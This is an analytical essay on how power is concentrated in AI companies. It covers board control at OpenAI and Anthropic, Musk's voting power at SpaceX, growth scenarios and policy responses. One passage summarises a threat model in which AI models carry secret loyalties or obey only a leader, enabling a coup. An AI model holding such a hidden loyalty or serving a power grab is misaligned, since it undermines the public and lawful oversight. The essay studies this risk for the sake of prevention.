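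Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints and removes all of the company's directors. Many of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. A safety committee within the Foundation can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, however, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker also quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

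A legal right can give its holder little power in practice, as happened at OpenAI. Its board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees and investors revolted. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

Musk's control of SpaceX is more direct. He held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed its shares, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Investors expected him to hold 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity afterward, according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). Only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls those votes. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. The filing also contains an arbitration bylaw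 that limits shareholders' ability to sue the company.

Investors have accepted these terms. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with such shares have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to a figure Lichtenberg cites.

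Investors who cannot outvote a founder can still refuse to fund the next round. This gives them some influence over OpenAI, which needs their money every year, and much less over Anthropic, whose customers now cover most of its costs. A company that turns capital into revenue therefore becomes less dependent on its investors.

### Power without cooperation

OpenAI's employees decided the outcome in 2023 because the company could not function without them. A leader who wants to seize power illegally similarly needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many attempts fail when they refuse.

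*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace people who might refuse orders with AI that obeys only him. A developer could give its models a secret loyalty that persists after governments and armies adopt them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade or build weapons better than anyone else.

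Concentration matters most for the last of these, exclusive access to the best AI, which nobody has when several companies are within months of each other. Concentration also makes a secret loyalty more dangerous, since one compromised model could spread through many institutions. Nobody has attempted such a coup, and today's models are too unreliable to run an army. But the report's scenarios don't require a company to dominate the whole economy. A head of state with enough influence over one leading developer could carry out several of them.

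### Could one company outgrow the economy?

The most extreme worry is that a company could become more powerful than governments just by growing. The argument needs five premises:

1. AI automates AI research, so better models produce still better models without many more people.
2. AI and robots can do most other work, so the leader can expand into almost any industry.
3. The leader stays ahead and keeps a large part of the gains as profit.
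4. It reinvests the profit at a return well above the economy's growth rate, and the return doesn't fall much as the company grows.
5. No government taxes, regulates or takes over enough of the company to stop it.

Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion is about 0.06% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. If the revenue tripled every year and world output grew by 5% a year, the two would be equal in a little over seven years. But revenue overstates a company's own output, because much of it pays for what other companies produce. Anthropic spent about three quarters of its first-half revenue on compute, so at most a quarter was its own contribution. Chip makers and data-center owners would get much of the growth.

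In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, also for Forethought, Davidson (2025) found it plausible that a country leading in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without conquering anyone. The argument rests on accelerating growth. If a leader's output doubles every 12 months, it always produces about 1.2 times as much as a rival following the same path three months behind. Suppose instead the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The leader then produces 1.2 times as much as the rival after 12 months, twice as much after 21, and almost five times as much after just over 23.

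A company has a weaker position than a country because it has no territory or army, and its staff, chips and property are subject to other people's laws. The closest historical case is the English East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army, but Parliament still took its territories away in 1858.

The first of the five premises has the most support. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. But the parts of research that AI cannot speed up limit how much faster research as a whole can go. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, research goes only about nine times faster. Experiments need compute, and chip factories and power plants take years to build. Physical bottlenecks are an even greater obstacle to the second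 premise, because robots, mines and factories have to exist before AI can run them.

Rivals of similar strength are the main problem for the third. No company had a clear lead at the end of 2026. Accelerating growth would widen even a small lead, but only if rivals could not buy, copy or steal the leader's methods. Competition also passes most of the gains to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948.

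The fourth premise could fail even if the leader had no rivals, because a company as large as an industry raises the price of the chips, electricity and land it needs and lowers the price of what it sells. Returns of 30% on the first $100 billion are therefore weak evidence of the returns on the next $10 trillion.

Ordinary taxes would slow such a company's growth but not stop it. If it earned 30% a year on everything it reinvested while the economy grew by 5%, its share of the economy would rise a hundredfold in about 22 years. A 21% tax on its profits, the US federal rate, would lengthen this to 28 years. The tax would have to be 83% to keep its share constant. In practice, a growing company may owe very little, because US law since 2025 has let companies deduct most equipment and domestic research costs immediately.

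Governments have stronger tools than taxes. They can block exports, break up a company, force it to license its technology or seize it. The fifth premise therefore depends on whether the company has gained enough political influence to prevent governments from using these tools before it becomes too large to control. Election spending did not bring that influence in 2026, but a government that relied on the company for its army and administration might hesitate to act against it.

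All five premises have to hold for years. On the evidence of 2026, that seems unlikely for a single company but much more likely for a small group of companies or for the country where they operate. Accelerating growth would leave governments little time to respond, so the low probability is not a good reason to wait.

### The case for a few strong companies

Some people would rather have a few large developers than many small ones, partly because six companies are easier to inspect than the dozens that publish open-weight models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A small developer under pressure to survive may lack both the staff for such tests and a reputation to protect.

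Wide dispersal of AI has its own dangers. If thousands of people can run a model that helps to design a weapon, one of them may use it to do so. Large companies can also restrain each other. Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders, for example, funded opposite sides in the midterms, and each has an interest in exposing the other's safety failures.

But the same companies can join forces when their interests agree, as they did when they asked for an antitrust exemption. A company that regulators can easily supervise is also easy for a president to pressure, and the government's treatment of Anthropic shows that this pressure can be unrelated to safety. A few developers that compete with each other and answer to courts and Congress as well as the White House would avoid the worst of both problems, though nothing guarantees that the number will stay at a few.

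### Responses outside competition law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House announced the Accord's first deadlines, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

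The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before the standards are ready. They also choose the auditors, and no law requires them to continue the audits. But outside auditors could in principle check for the dangers that Forethought describes, such as hidden loyalties in a model or an executive's private access to an unrestricted version, which ordinary safety tests would probably miss.

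Tax proposals target the money itself. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) suggested that developers promise to give away a rising share of their profits if these ever reach an extraordinary fraction of world output. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely, but someone has to enforce it against a company that has become very rich. Anthropic has taken a partial step by placing about 5% of its shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price, in its own Public Benefit Fund.

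*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman 2021) proposes that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a fund owned by all American adults. A company could not avoid the tax by reinvesting its profits, and after 20 years the fund would own about 40% of each company. However, holding 40% of Anthropic's Class A shares would not be enough to elect a single director, so this kind of public ownership would spread the wealth without changing who holds power.

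Trump has shown interest in discussing government stakes in major AI companies, according to Puresource News. The government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025. A government that owns part of an AI company might get a say in its decisions, but it would also profit from protecting the company against competitors and regulation.

Changes to corporate governance could directly affect who controls AI companies. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to SpaceX's governance structure in a letter to the company. CII (2026) calls "one share, one vote" a bedrock principle, and the council has long asked companies with unequal voting rights to end them within seven years of listing. Requiring equal voting rights would make founders answerable, but mainly to fund managers who want higher profits. It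 would also have prevented Anthropic from giving a majority of its board seats to trustees with no stake in those profits.

More modest rules would avoid this conflict. Governments or stock exchanges could require AI companies to publish documents such as the Trust's agreement, state who can approve or stop a model's release, and report when a chief executive overrules a safety committee. These rules would not take control away from Musk or Anthropic's founders, but regulators and courts would know whom to hold responsible.
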